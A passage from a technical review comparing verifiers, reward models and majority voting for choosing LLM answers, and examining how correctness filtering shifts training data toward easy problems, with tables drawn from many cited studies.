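| One check | 0.90 | 0.30 | 14% |
| Five passes, independent errors | 0.59 | 0.002 | 93% |
| Five passes, shared false positives | 0.59 | 0.28 | 10% |
| Five passes, all errors shared | 0.90 | 0.30 | 14% |

In the third row, the repeated checks make the filter worse. Because correct proofs are rejected at random, the repeated checks remove a third of the correct proofs that a single check would have accepted, but they still accept most of the convincing wrong ones. Even in the favourable case, the system needs about 31 proofs on average before it accepts one, compared with three for a single check.

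Published tests give more support to the pessimistic rows. Iyengar's judges tended to repeat their mistakes, and Pandit and colleagues found much the same on olympiad proofs. They drew 32 quick assessments per solution from gpt-oss-20B. Majority votes over up to 16 of these were hardly better than a single assessment, but letting the model reason for longer raised the score from 59.7 to 70.9. A score of 100 would mean the verifier accepts every correct step and rejects every wrong one.

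Different kinds of check may also be less likely to fail together. Song and colleagues had the same model judge answers in several ways, including a yes-or-no verdict with written reasoning and a score from 1 to 10. For Qwen-1.5 7B, the correlations between the methods' outputs were low, ranging from 0.18 to 0.39. Keeping only the answers that passed every method improved the gap whenever each method was useful on its own. But these were grade-school problems, and rephrasing the question doesn't give a model facts it lacks.

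## Choosing an answer at inference: verifier against majority vote

A majority vote uses only how often each answer appears, which a verifier that checks solutions one at a time does not take into account. This frequency is informative because correct solutions to a problem all end in the same answer, while mistakes can lead to many different ones.

### Why a vote is hard to beat

A vote can succeed even when most samples are wrong. If 30% of samples give the right answer and the other 70% are spread over dozens of wrong ones, the right answer wins. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured this effect on 256 solutions to each MATH-500 problem from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. A single solution was correct about 27% of the time, but the vote was correct on 45% of the problems. More than half of the solutions were correct on only 20% of the problems, so more than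 half of the vote's successes came from problems that the model usually got wrong.

The table compares majority vote with a verifier on three sets of 16 samples. The verifier accepts a fraction t of correct solutions and a fraction f of wrong ones, where t is 0.8 in the first two rows and 0.6 in the last, and f is 0.3 in every row. Scattered wrong answers are all different. The last column gives the expected number of accepted votes for each of the two leading answers.

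| Samples | Plain vote | Chance that a random accepted candidate is correct | Vote among accepted candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 correct, 6 scattered wrong | Right, 10 to 1 | 82% | Right, 8.0 to 0.3 |
| 5 correct, 7 sharing a wrong answer, 4 scattered | Wrong, 7 to 5 | 55% | Right, 4.0 to 2.1 |
| 2 correct, 9 sharing a wrong answer, 5 scattered | Wrong, 9 to 2 | 22% | Wrong, 2.7 to 1.2 |

With ten correct samples, the filter raises the share of correct solutions from 63% to 82%. Returning one accepted candidate is still less reliable than the majority vote, which is certain to be right. It ignores the agreement among the other candidates, which a vote among the accepted ones would use.

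When five samples are correct and seven share a wrong answer, the plain vote picks the wrong answer, but filtering with the verifier can change the result. If the verifier's verdicts are independent, the right answer gets more accepted votes than the common wrong one 83% of the time and ties with it another 11%. But the seven wrong solutions may also share a mistake, and the verifier may accept or reject them all together. If it treats every copy of an answer alike, the right answer wins only when the verifier accepts it and rejects the common wrong one, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%.

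On expected counts, a vote among accepted candidates favours the right answer over its main rival when

t/f > (votes for the most common wrong answer) / (votes for the right answer).

With five correct samples, the right-hand side is 1.4 and t/f is 2.7; with two, they are 4.5 and 2. The verifier therefore needs a much higher t/f on hard problems when the generator keeps making the same mistake. In the last row, a random accepted candidate is right 22% of the time and a random unfiltered one 12.5% of the time, so even a single random sample is more likely to be right than the plain vote.

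### Where reward models lost to the vote

Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, compared voting with best-of-8 on four mathematics competitions of 30 problems each. They used two AceMath reward models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters. To reduce noise, they drew 128 solutions per problem and averaged over 16 groups of eight. The Qwen3 generators can write a long reasoning trace before the solution ("thinking") or skip it. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two of the competitions.

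| Generator and competition | One sample | Vote | Best-of-8, 7B | Best-of-8, 72B | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B thinking, AIME 2024 | 50.9 | 67.9 | 59.4 | 56.6 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B thinking, HMMT 2025 | 22.8 | 26.7 | 22.5 | 22.0 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-8B thinking, AIME 2024 | 74.2 | 81.6 | 78.6 | 80.3 | 85.6 |
| Qwen3-8B thinking, HMMT 2025 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 44.2 | 46.2 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B not thinking, AIME 2024 | 11.8 | 18.1 | 23.3 | 26.3 | 32.8 |
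| Qwen3-1.7B not thinking, HMMT 2025 | 3.4 | 7.3 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 14.1 |

In thinking mode, majority voting beat best-of-8 in 15 of the 16 comparisons across the four competitions. Best-of-8 sometimes did worse than a single sample, which means that choosing by score was worse than choosing at random. On HMMT 2024, for example, selecting with the 7-billion-parameter reward model lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 41.6% to 37.4%.

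Without the long reasoning, the same reward models beat majority vote in seven of eight comparisons, although the generator's average solve rate was between 3% and 12%. A low solve rate therefore doesn't by itself favour the vote. Zhao and colleagues suggest that scorers help more when the generator's output is weak or noisy, which fits the earlier evidence that weak generators' mistakes are easier to catch. Still, even the best reward model selected correct answers for only 9% of the HMMT 2025 problems.

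Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) found a smaller gap between verifiers and majority vote in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained process reward models of two sizes and used them to choose among 64 solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scoring each solution by multiplying its step scores. For comparison, they included a 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model.

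| Benchmark | Vote | Process model, 7B | Process model, 72B | Outcome model, 72B | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 82.0 | 96.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 77.5 | 67.5 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 95.0 |
| GaoKao 2023 | 73.8 | 75.8 | 77.4 | 77.7 | 86.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 51.1 | 51.4 | 55.3 | 54.1 | 73.5 |
| Minerva Math | 34.6 | 33.8 | 38.6 | 37.5 | 56.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 50.0 |
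| Average | 56.3 | 56.1 | 59.2 | 60.5 | 76.3 |

The larger process model beat the vote on five of the six benchmarks, while the smaller one did slightly worse than the vote on average. The outcome model's 20-point lead on AIME is only six problems out of 30, so it isn't strong evidence that verifiers help on hard problems. The vote's lead on AMC, another competition, is just as fragile, at one to four problems out of 40.

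These are also some of the best results for reward models of that period. Zhang and colleagues tested nine other process reward models on the same samples, and all averaged below majority vote, with scores from 45.7% to 55.2%. A stronger generator also reduced the benefit. In a separate test with eight samples and seven benchmarks, the 72-billion-parameter process reward model beat majority vote by 3.1 points with a 7-billion-parameter generator and by 0.5 points with a 72-billion-parameter one.

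### Why more samples can make the choice worse

*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan et al., 2025) describes best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct solution and the highest-scoring wrong one. At a solve rate of 5%, 64 samples contain about three correct solutions and 61 wrong ones, so there are about 20 times as many chances for a wrong solution to get an unusually high score.

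Drawing more samples can make best-of-N less accurate, because selecting the highest score favors the solutions that the verifier overrates most. Suppose 5% of the generator's solutions are correct, and the verifier scores them above all wrong solutions except one rare kind, which makes up 1% of samples and always gets the top score. Best-of-N then succeeds if the samples include a correct solution and none of the rare kind, which has probability 0.99ᴺ − 0.94ᴺ.

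| Samples N | Chance that best-of-N is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 32 | 59% |
| 64 | 51% |
| 128 | 28% |
| 256 | 8% |

At first, extra samples help mainly by supplying a correct solution. After about 35 samples, they mainly raise the chance of including an incorrect solution that the verifier misjudges. This verifier would look excellent when tested on a random sample of solutions, since it misjudges only one in a hundred.

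Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Best-of-Majority*. If the reward model's average squared error is held fixed, the worst-case loss from best-of-N grows at least in proportion to the square root of N until it reaches a constant level. The theorem concerns specially constructed problems, but they saw a similar trend on AIME 2024. With Qwen3-4B as the generator and the smaller AceMath model as the verifier, best-of-N accuracy tended to fall as N rose from 100 to 2,000. This is worse than the ceiling on resampling, where extra samples stop helping but do not lower accuracy.

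More samples can also hurt a vote. With enough of them, the vote settles on the generator's most common answer, so adding samples helps only when that answer is right. Suppose the generator gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and scattered wrong answers the rest of the time. A single sample is right 30% of the time. A vote of 100 samples is right only about 11% of the time, and a vote of 400 less than 1% of the time, even though coverage (the chance that at least one sample is right) approaches 100%.

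Across a whole benchmark, the gains and losses partly cancel. In Bay and Yearick's data, the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples. Their measurements therefore support a plateau more clearly than the harm their title suggests.

### Correct answers that the vote misses

Coverage kept rising in the same experiment and reached 88% at 256 samples. On 43% of the problems, the generator had found the right answer but the vote didn't select it. The gap was smaller on the easier GSM8K. With 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B, coverage was 100% and the vote was right on 87% of problems. These gaps overstate what a good verifier could recover, because lucky guesses inflate coverage, especially over 10,000 attempts.

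The third Progress Prize of the AI Mathematical Olympiad, in 2026, used harder problems. Each entry had five hours and one graphics processor to solve 50 olympiad-level problems. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes an entry that drew eight solutions per problem from gpt-oss-120b and took a vote, giving more weight to solutions the model wrote with greater confidence. It averaged 39.3 correct answers over 21 runs, with a best of 42. According to the competition's organisers, the same model's coverage was about 45.5 problems with 20 samples per problem and 49 with 100.

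Nitarach attributes the gap to problems where a wrong answer received more votes than the correct one. That probably explains part of the gap, but the comparison can't show how much, because the vote used eight samples and the coverage figure used 20. On some problems, the correct answer may not have appeared among the eight.

Attempts to make the samples err in different ways didn't help. Nitarach gave different samples different instructions, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. An equal mix of four instructions scored 38, and no variant reliably beat the original prompt. Drawing more samples within the same time limit hurt a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. Its score fell from 31 with eight samples to 26 with 32 samples, because each attempt had less time and was less likely to succeed.

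### Where verifiers did better

Strong verifiers have beaten majority voting on questions about long videos. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B wrote eight answers to each multiple-choice question, and a second model processed the video again and picked one. Because the second model could also answer the questions directly, the study tested it on that too. The table shows the results for Muse Spark 1.1, a strong model from Meta. The last column is calculated from the reported differences.

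| Benchmark | Vote | Muse choosing among the answers | Muse answering alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TempCompass | 79.2 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| MLVU-Test | 73.2 | 74.0 | 68.3 |
| Video-Holmes | 59.1 | 61.9 | 59.4 |
| VRBench | 91.0 | 87.8 | 84.1 |

On TempCompass, Muse as a verifier beat the majority vote over Qwen's eight answers by 8 points, but it did slightly better when it answered without seeing them. The gain came from using a better model, and generating the Qwen answers first only added compute. When Muse also wrote the candidates, the vote rose to 87.5% and Muse no longer improved on it as a verifier. On VRBench, where the vote was already right 91% of the time, verifying with either Muse or the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol lowered accuracy.

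On Video-Holmes, the hardest of these benchmarks, only the two strongest verifiers beat majority vote, Muse by 2.8 points and GPT-5.6 Sol by 3.1. Verifiers sometimes pick an option that none of the eight candidates chose, and the usual scoring credits it if correct. Under stricter scoring, which credits only answers from the candidates, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

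A weak verifier can be much more accurate when choosing among candidate answers than when answering alone, and still be less accurate than majority vote. Phi-3.5-Vision answered 32.5% of the Video-Holmes questions correctly by itself and 51.8% when choosing among Qwen's answers, which was 7 points below the vote. Comparing that result only with its own accuracy would have made the verifier look useful. On another benchmark, Phi-3.5-Vision picked option A up to 8 points more often than A was the right answer.

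Majority voting isn't possible for every task. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) studied models that use a computer's command line to do tasks such as repairing software or setting up a server. Two successful attempts can leave the computer in different states, so the no-verifier baseline is a single random attempt rather than a vote. Qwen3.5-9B made 32 attempts at each task, and three models scored the records of these attempts. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the top-scoring attempt succeeded and, in brackets, the share of the gap between a random attempt and coverage that the verifier recovered.

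| Benchmark | No verifier (random attempt) | Qwen3.5-9B | Tmax-9B | GLM-5.2 | Perfect verifier (coverage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite | 42.0 | 54.2 (28%) | 55.4 (31%) | 64.6 (53%) | 85.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 21.6 | 35.8 (41%) | 37.2 (45%) | 44.0 (65%) | 56.2 |

All three verifiers helped, including Qwen checking its own work, and they recovered a larger share of the gap on the harder benchmark. One likely reason is that the records contain outside evidence, such as error messages and test results.

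Even so, some tasks were too hard for the small verifier to judge. On a task where only one of the 32 attempts succeeded, Qwen rated 31 attempts as successes, so its choice was no better than random. GLM-5.2 picked the successful attempt. Suvarna and colleagues found the same ranking of verifiers on attempts by other generators, with GLM-5.2 recovering 52% to 74% of the gap and the two small models 22% to 47%.

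A small verifier can also do well after training for a narrow task. Korman (2026), *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, uses Countdown, in which a player combines four given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The verifier is a language model that takes the problem and a proposed answer, then calculates how probable the generator's reasoning is. Training makes it assign higher probabilities to reasoning that ends in a correct answer. With a 0.6-billion-parameter generator, selection accuracy was 75.3% for majority vote and 96.9% for the verifier. The verifier's figure is higher than the generator's 91% coverage with 32 samples, so it probably leaves out problems for which every sample was wrong.

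Countdown is an easy case for a verifier, however, because a few lines of code can check any answer perfectly by working out the arithmetic. Different expressions can also reach the same target, which may split the correct votes. The result shows that a trained verifier can greatly outperform a vote, but it is weak evidence that one would do so on problems that are hard to check.

### Combining votes and scores

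A vote and a verifier can fail on different problems, so many systems combine them. The simplest combination, adding up the verifier's scores for each answer, can do worse than either method alone. On HMMT 2025, with Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, Zhao and colleagues found that a score-weighted vote using the smaller reward model was right 17.7% of the time, compared with 22.5% for best-of-8 and 26.7% for the plain vote.

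The scale of the scores may cause the failure in some cases. If a method adds up raw scores and these are negative, every extra vote lowers an answer's total. An answer backed by six candidates that score −1 each has a total of −6, so it loses to an answer backed by a single candidate that scores −2.

A weighted vote can choose a wrong answer even when the verifier scores answers accurately. Suppose the right answer always scores 1 and every wrong answer scores 0.5. A wrong answer that is more than twice as common as the right one still wins the weighted vote, and drawing more samples makes this more certain. Di and colleagues prove that weighted voting can fail in this way even when the reward model makes no errors.

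The paper's own method, Best-of-Majority, discards answers that appear too rarely, then returns the remaining answer with the highest average score. This protects it from a rare wrong solution with an extreme score. On MATH-500, with Qwen3-4B as the generator, it solved 87.4% of problems at the best of five frequency thresholds, compared with 86.4% for majority vote and 83.6% for best-of-N. At the lowest threshold, its accuracy was 86.0%, slightly below majority vote.

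The screening step can discard correct answers on hard problems. The best threshold required an answer to make up at least 1.5% of the samples, so a correct answer that appears in 1% of them would fail, however highly the verifier scored it. The ideal threshold depends on how often the generator finds the right answer, which is unknown when the system selects one.

Rakhsha and colleagues reduce the influence of extreme scores in another way. Their method, Majority of the Bests, draws thousands of small random groups from the samples, takes the top-scoring candidate in each group, and holds a vote among these winners. A single wrong solution with the highest score would always win best-of-128. With groups of 11 drawn from the same 128 samples, it gets at most about 8% of the votes because it appears in only about that share of the groups.

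The next table shows accuracy with 128 samples from Qwen2.5-3B and a 3-billion-parameter reward model called GRM.

| Benchmark | Best-of-128 | Vote | Score-weighted vote | Majority of the Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.0 | 66.4 | 67.5 | 70.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 66.1 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 69.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, chemistry | 49.0 | 52.5 | 53.1 | 56.5 |
| GSM8K | 81.0 | 80.4 | 81.3 | 82.9 |
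| CommonsenseQA | 77.7 | 76.2 | 54.9 | 77.4 |

The method beat best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of generator, reward model and benchmark. It helped most when the generator and the reward model were both fairly good but not reliable. When the generator was weak and the reward model accurate, small groups hurt performance, because a group of 11 often contains no correct solution. Plain best-of-N works better on a hard problem if the verifier is good enough.

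Another option is to let a model read all the candidates together. Zhao and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to review eight solutions and write a final one, which can combine correct parts of several attempts. On HMMT 2025, it was right 32.1% of the time, against 26.7% for the vote. It also raised accuracy on Qwen3-8B's solutions from 56.4% to 60.7%, although that larger model had written none of its training examples. The gains were largest when few samples agreed on the leading answer. Without the training, the same model did worse than the vote on AIME 2024, at 63.6% against 67.9%.

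A system can also combine several verifiers. If their errors are independent, each acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by t/f, and each rejection multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − f). Suppose one verifier has t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, and a more lenient one has t = 0.9 and f = 0.6. The table shows how the odds change when the two disagree.

| Stricter verifier | Lenient verifier | Odds multiplied by |
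|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Rejects | 4 × 0.25 = 1 |
| Rejects | Accepts | 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 |

Counting acceptances would rate these two candidates equally, but correctly weighted verdicts favour the one that the stricter verifier accepts. The weights depend on each verifier's error rates, which may differ on hard problems.

Adding verifiers helps less when they make the same mistakes. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine different judge models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the standard formula for correlated samples, nine such judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about two, independent judges.

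## What filtering removes from training data

When a verifier filters training data, the model isn't trained on the solutions it discards. Even a verifier that makes no mistakes therefore shrinks the dataset and changes which problems the dataset covers. At inference, discarded solutions don't matter once the system has returned a correct answer.

### The shift towards easy problems

Suppose a generator writes four solutions to each training problem and a perfect verifier keeps only the correct ones. On average, 3.6 solutions remain for a problem with a solve rate of p = 0.9, and 0.2 remain for one with p = 0.05. The harder problem has a 0.95⁴, or 81%, chance of losing all four solutions and dropping out of the dataset. The table extends the calculation to a set with equal numbers of problems at five solve rates, so each group supplies 20% of the solutions before filtering.

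| Solve rate p | Solutions kept out of 4 | Chance that the problem disappears | Share of the filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.60 | 0.01% | 54% |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 6% | 30% |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 41% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 81% | 3% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 96% | 0.6% |

Drawing more samples for every problem keeps some hard problems in the training data but doesn't change the shares in the last column. With 100 samples per problem, the problem with p = 0.05 drops out less than 1% of the time, but it still contributes only 5 solutions on average, compared with 90 for the easiest problem. False negatives reduce the data further, because the verifier throws out some correct solutions.

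In *Aryabhata*, Rastogi, Dharashivkar and Varma (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for the mathematics part of India's Joint Entrance Examination. Their generator produced four solutions to each of about 130,000 questions with known answers.

| Correct solutions out of 4 | Questions | Share of questions | Share of accepted solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31,470 | 24% | 0% |
| 1 | 9,647 | 7% | 3% |
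| 2 | 9,066 | 7% | 5% |
| 3 | 12,643 | 10% | 11% |
| 4 | 67,247 | 52% | 80% |

Questions that the generator always answered correctly supplied 80% of the accepted solutions. Rastogi and colleagues used only a tenth of these solutions, which cut their share of the fine-tuning set to about 29%. This made the mix of solved questions more balanced, but the set still lacked the 31,470 unsolved questions, which the developers could use only in later reinforcement learning. Some of those questions may have had faulty answer keys, in which case losing them did no harm.

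A similar shift occurred in MetaMathQA, a widely used training set with solutions generated by GPT-3.5. The MATH collection grades its problems by difficulty from level 1 to level 5. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *DART-Math* that MetaMathQA had no new correct solution for 51.1% of the level-5 problems. Level 5 has the most training problems in MATH, but it supplied only 10.5% of the new solutions, the smallest share of any level.

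Tong and colleagues then tested whether the mix of problems matters when every solution has a correct answer. They built three training sets of about 590,000 examples each, using the same 7-billion-parameter generator and the same kind of answer check. For the standard set, the generator made an equal number of attempts at each problem. For the "uniform" set, it sampled solutions until each problem had 40 correct ones. For the "harder" set, the number of correct solutions rose with the problem's failure rate, up to 192 for the hardest. A cap limited the attempts at problems the generator could almost never solve. The table shows accuracy on MATH in per cent.

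| Model trained | Standard | Uniform | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 39.7 | 45.3 | 46.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.7 | 43.5 | 45.5 |
| Llama3-70B | 53.1 | 54.9 | 56.1 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 53.0 | 52.9 | 53.6 |

Changing the mix added almost 7 points for the two weaker general models and almost nothing for DeepSeekMath, possibly because it had already learned most of what it could from these problems. The harder mix lowered all four models' accuracy on the easy problems in GSM8K by 0.6 to 1.4 points.

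Accuracy on MATH hardly changed when Tong and colleagues made sure that the standard set had at least one correct solution to every problem, including the hard ones. But a single solution helped a lot with easy problems. Including one for each problem in a small version of the harder set raised GSM8K accuracy by about 8 points. All three sets contained only accepted solutions, so these results don't show whether an unfiltered set would have done better.

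### Quantity against purity

A filter also leaves less data to train on. Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, ran a small experiment that separates this loss from the benefit of cleaner data. A 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 answered questions about dates, and 170 of its solutions passed an answer check. Ho and colleagues then read the reasoning in those solutions and found wrong or misleading steps in 28% of them, leaving 123 sound ones.

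Smaller GPT-3 models were fine-tuned on all 170 solutions, on the 123 sound ones, or on 123 drawn at random from the 170. The table shows the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly.

| Parameters | All 170 | 123 sound | 123 random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 17.1 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 38.7 | 28.8 | 18.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 60.4 | 55.0 | 50.5 |

With training sets of equal size, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 9.9 points higher on the sound solutions than on the random ones, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored 4.5 points higher. But losing 47 examples lowered their scores by 19.8 and 9.9 points, so the stricter filter left them 9.9 and 5.4 points worse overall. The smallest model did no better than guessing with any of the sets.

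The models are old, and the test had only 111 questions, so a difference of 9.9 points is 11 questions. The starting set had also already passed an answer check, so the experiment compared a strict filter with a looser one. Discarding a quarter of the data probably does much less harm when a model has 100,000 examples than when it has 170. Ho and colleagues could also generate more data easily. When they sampled eight solutions per question, still checking only the answers, the 6.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 60.4% to 83.8%.

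On hard problems, filtering raises precision more but also discards more solutions. When only 5% of solutions are correct, a perfect filter raises precision to 100% but discards 95% of the solutions, compared with 28% in the experiment on dates.

*Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares training on a full set of traces with training on only the correct ones, on competition mathematics. The method trains a reasoning model to write less. The model writes traces for 1,000 difficult problems. A related model without long reasoning then tries each problem with more and more of the trace as a hint, and the training example includes only as much of the trace as that model needed. If no hint is enough, the example includes the whole trace. Only 421 of the 1,000 traces had correct answers.

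| Training data | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 73.3 | 40.0 |
| All 1,000 traces | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| 421 correct traces | 43.3 | 33.3 |

The answer filter mainly removed long, exploratory traces on difficult problems. It reduced the standard deviation of trace length from about 36,300 tokens to about 8,300. Fan and colleagues argue that these long traces, even those with wrong final answers, teach a model to break a problem into parts, check intermediate results and correct itself.

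The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The full set is more than twice as large, and without a comparison to 421 randomly chosen traces, it's unclear how much of the difference comes from size. Each competition has 30 problems, so the leads are two problems on AIME and six on HMMT. Much of the larger lead may also be due to chance. The original model's scores match those of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and in the paper's main results, which average 16 samples per problem, that model scores 32.7% on HMMT with the full method rather than 53.3%. On AIME, training on either set lowered the model's score.

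Discarding exploratory traces can even help. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) ranks DeepSeek-R1's traces by how often they branch. Training Qwen3-8B on the half with the fewest branches, rather than on the full set, raised its score by 2.2 points on average and by 5.1 on AIME 2025. Removing the longest 20% of traces didn't bring a similar gain, so frequent branching seems to do more harm than length.

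### What wrong solutions can teach

A wrong solution to a hard problem may be a better training example than a correct solution to an easy one. *OpenCodeReasoning* (2025) reports a comparison on programming-contest problems. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions, and unit tests checked them. Each row of the table is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B.

| Training data | Solutions | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
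|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.3 |
| Failed the tests | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.5 |
| No filter | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.6 |

Training on the failed programs gave better results on LiveCodeBench because those programs came from harder problems. The two sets were the same size but differed in difficulty as well as correctness, so the result doesn't mean that a failed program is better training data than a working one for the same problem. When Gureja and colleagues held the problems fixed in their study of code filtering, training on the programs that passed gave results 3 points higher.

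In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) looked at wrong solutions more directly. They had Gemma-2-27B write 64 solutions to each training problem, then built one training set from the solutions with right answers and another from those with wrong answers. A third set contained the human-written solutions that came with the benchmark. The table shows the best accuracy that Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, reached while training on each set. MBPP tests Python programming. Countdown, the arithmetic game, has no human-written solutions.

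| Training solutions | MATH-500 | GSM8K | MBPP | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 17 | 29 | 22 | – |
| Model-written, wrong answer | 19 | 40 | 26 | 16 |
| Model-written, right answer | 23 | 38 | 29 | 36 |

Training on wrong model-written solutions worked better than training on correct human-written ones on all three benchmarks that had both. But a filter chooses between right and wrong solutions from the same generator, and in that comparison training on the right ones worked better on three of four benchmarks, by 20 points on Countdown. The exception, GSM8K, may again be due to problem difficulty. Chandra and colleagues had wrong solutions to only 594 of its problems, presumably ones that were harder for the generator, but drew the right solutions at random from nearly 7,000.

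The human solutions may have done poorly because a model learns more easily from text that resembles what it would write itself, and another language model's text resembles it more than a person's does. The training loss at the start of fine-tuning, which is lower for text the model can predict better, is consistent with this. On MATH, it was 0.86 for the human solutions, 0.57 for the correct model-written ones and 0.58 for the incorrect ones.

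A test of this explanation used Gemma-2-27B to paraphrase the human solutions without changing their content. Training on the paraphrases instead of the originals raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 17% to 20% for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 30% to 37% for a 9-billion-parameter one. The larger model had reached only 34% with correct model-written solutions, so correct text in a familiar style was the best training data for it. But paraphrasing made the text only slightly more predictable to the model (perplexity fell from 4.00 to 3.87), so it may have helped in some other way, such as by making the steps clearer.

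A familiar style doesn't make up for bad reasoning. Chandra and colleagues also asked the generator for thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with correct ones. The 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell steadily as the share of flawed solutions grew.

| Share of thoroughly flawed solutions | Accuracy | Starting training loss |
|---|---|---|
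| 0% | 23% | 0.57 |
| 25% | 18% | 0.55 |
| 50% | 14% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 12% | 0.58 |
| 100% | 8% | 0.59 |

The starting loss hardly varied across the five sets, so by this measure they were equally close to the model's own style, and the fall in accuracy came from the errors. Training on ordinary wrong-answer solutions gave 19% accuracy, about the same as the mixture in which a quarter of the solutions were flawed. Many wrong-answer solutions are mostly right. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's and found that six had only minor problems, such as an arithmetic slip.

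They also read ten of the model's solutions that reached the right answer and found four that were fundamentally flawed. In one problem, a student must choose four courses from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin, including English and at least one of Algebra and Geometry. There are three choices with both mathematics courses, three with only Algebra and three with only Geometry, for a total of nine. The model counted the three choices with both mathematics courses three times and also got nine. An answer checker would keep this solution and discard a sounder one that set the problem up properly but added wrongly at the end.

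Some experiments suggest that a trace's content may matter less than its form. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained half-billion-parameter models from scratch to find the shortest path through a maze. Each training example contained the steps of a search algorithm followed by the path. When they replaced each maze's steps with those from a different maze, the models did about as well as those trained on the correct traces, and better on types of maze that weren't in the training data. This finding may not hold beyond mazes, because in the earlier experiment on synthetic word problems, training on traces from unrelated problems made models much worse at longer problems. Both experiments also kept the final answers in the training data correct, so they are evidence about the effect of invalid steps, not wrong answers.

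### Ways to keep hard problems

The most direct remedy is to draw more samples for hard problems and keep filtering. If a model solves a problem with probability p, each correct solution takes 1/p attempts on average, so 40 of them take about 44 attempts at p = 0.9 and 4,000 at p = 0.01. Tong and colleagues would have needed about 5 million samples to fill the quota for 90% of the problems in their uniform set, and more than 15 million for the harder one. They filled it for more than 95%, which took about 150 million samples in total and the equivalent of 160 days on one A100 graphics processor. They point out that a developer only has to generate the data once and can then train many models on it. They also suggest that stopping at 85% or 90% might have worked nearly as well.

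In *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) use samples more sparingly. Their generator might make two attempts at every problem, then ten more at each unsolved problem, then 100 more at each one still unsolved. The table shows what this schedule produces on average with a perfect verifier.

| Solve rate p | Attempts | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.30 | 8.3 | 2.5 |
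| 0.05 | 65 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.0 |

The easy problem no longer dominates, and the system avoids the 110 extra attempts it would have made on that problem if it treated all problems equally. Liu and colleagues select medium-length solutions from the accepted ones to avoid incomplete and repetitive solutions. This could remove the long traces that hard problems tend to need.

Heavy sampling has another drawback when the verifier checks only the final answer, as it did for Tong and colleagues. If the model reaches the right answer to a hard problem more often by lucky guesses than by sound reasoning, extra attempts bring the problem back into the dataset, but mostly with bad reasoning.

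Hints can replace some of the failed attempts. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) proposes showing the generator the answer or a worked explanation, or letting it try first and then guiding it. This takes fewer samples, but someone has to supply the hints, and a generator that is given the answer may produce a justification for it instead of a derivation.

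*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) inserts hints only where a solution has failed. A generator, Qwen3-30B, attempts a problem, and a stronger tutor model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares the attempt with a reference solution. If the attempt fails, the system discards everything after the last useful paragraph. The tutor then writes a hint in the generator's style, and the generator continues from there. The weakest hint names only the next goal, while the strongest carries out the step where the generator is stuck. Hints get stronger when the generator stalls and weaker when it makes progress.

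The generator solved 768 of 2,500 olympiad and AIME problems unaided and another 1,362 with hints. Mahdavi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on several versions of the data and tested it on 90 AIME problems and 45 olympiad proof problems, with 32 attempts at each proof.

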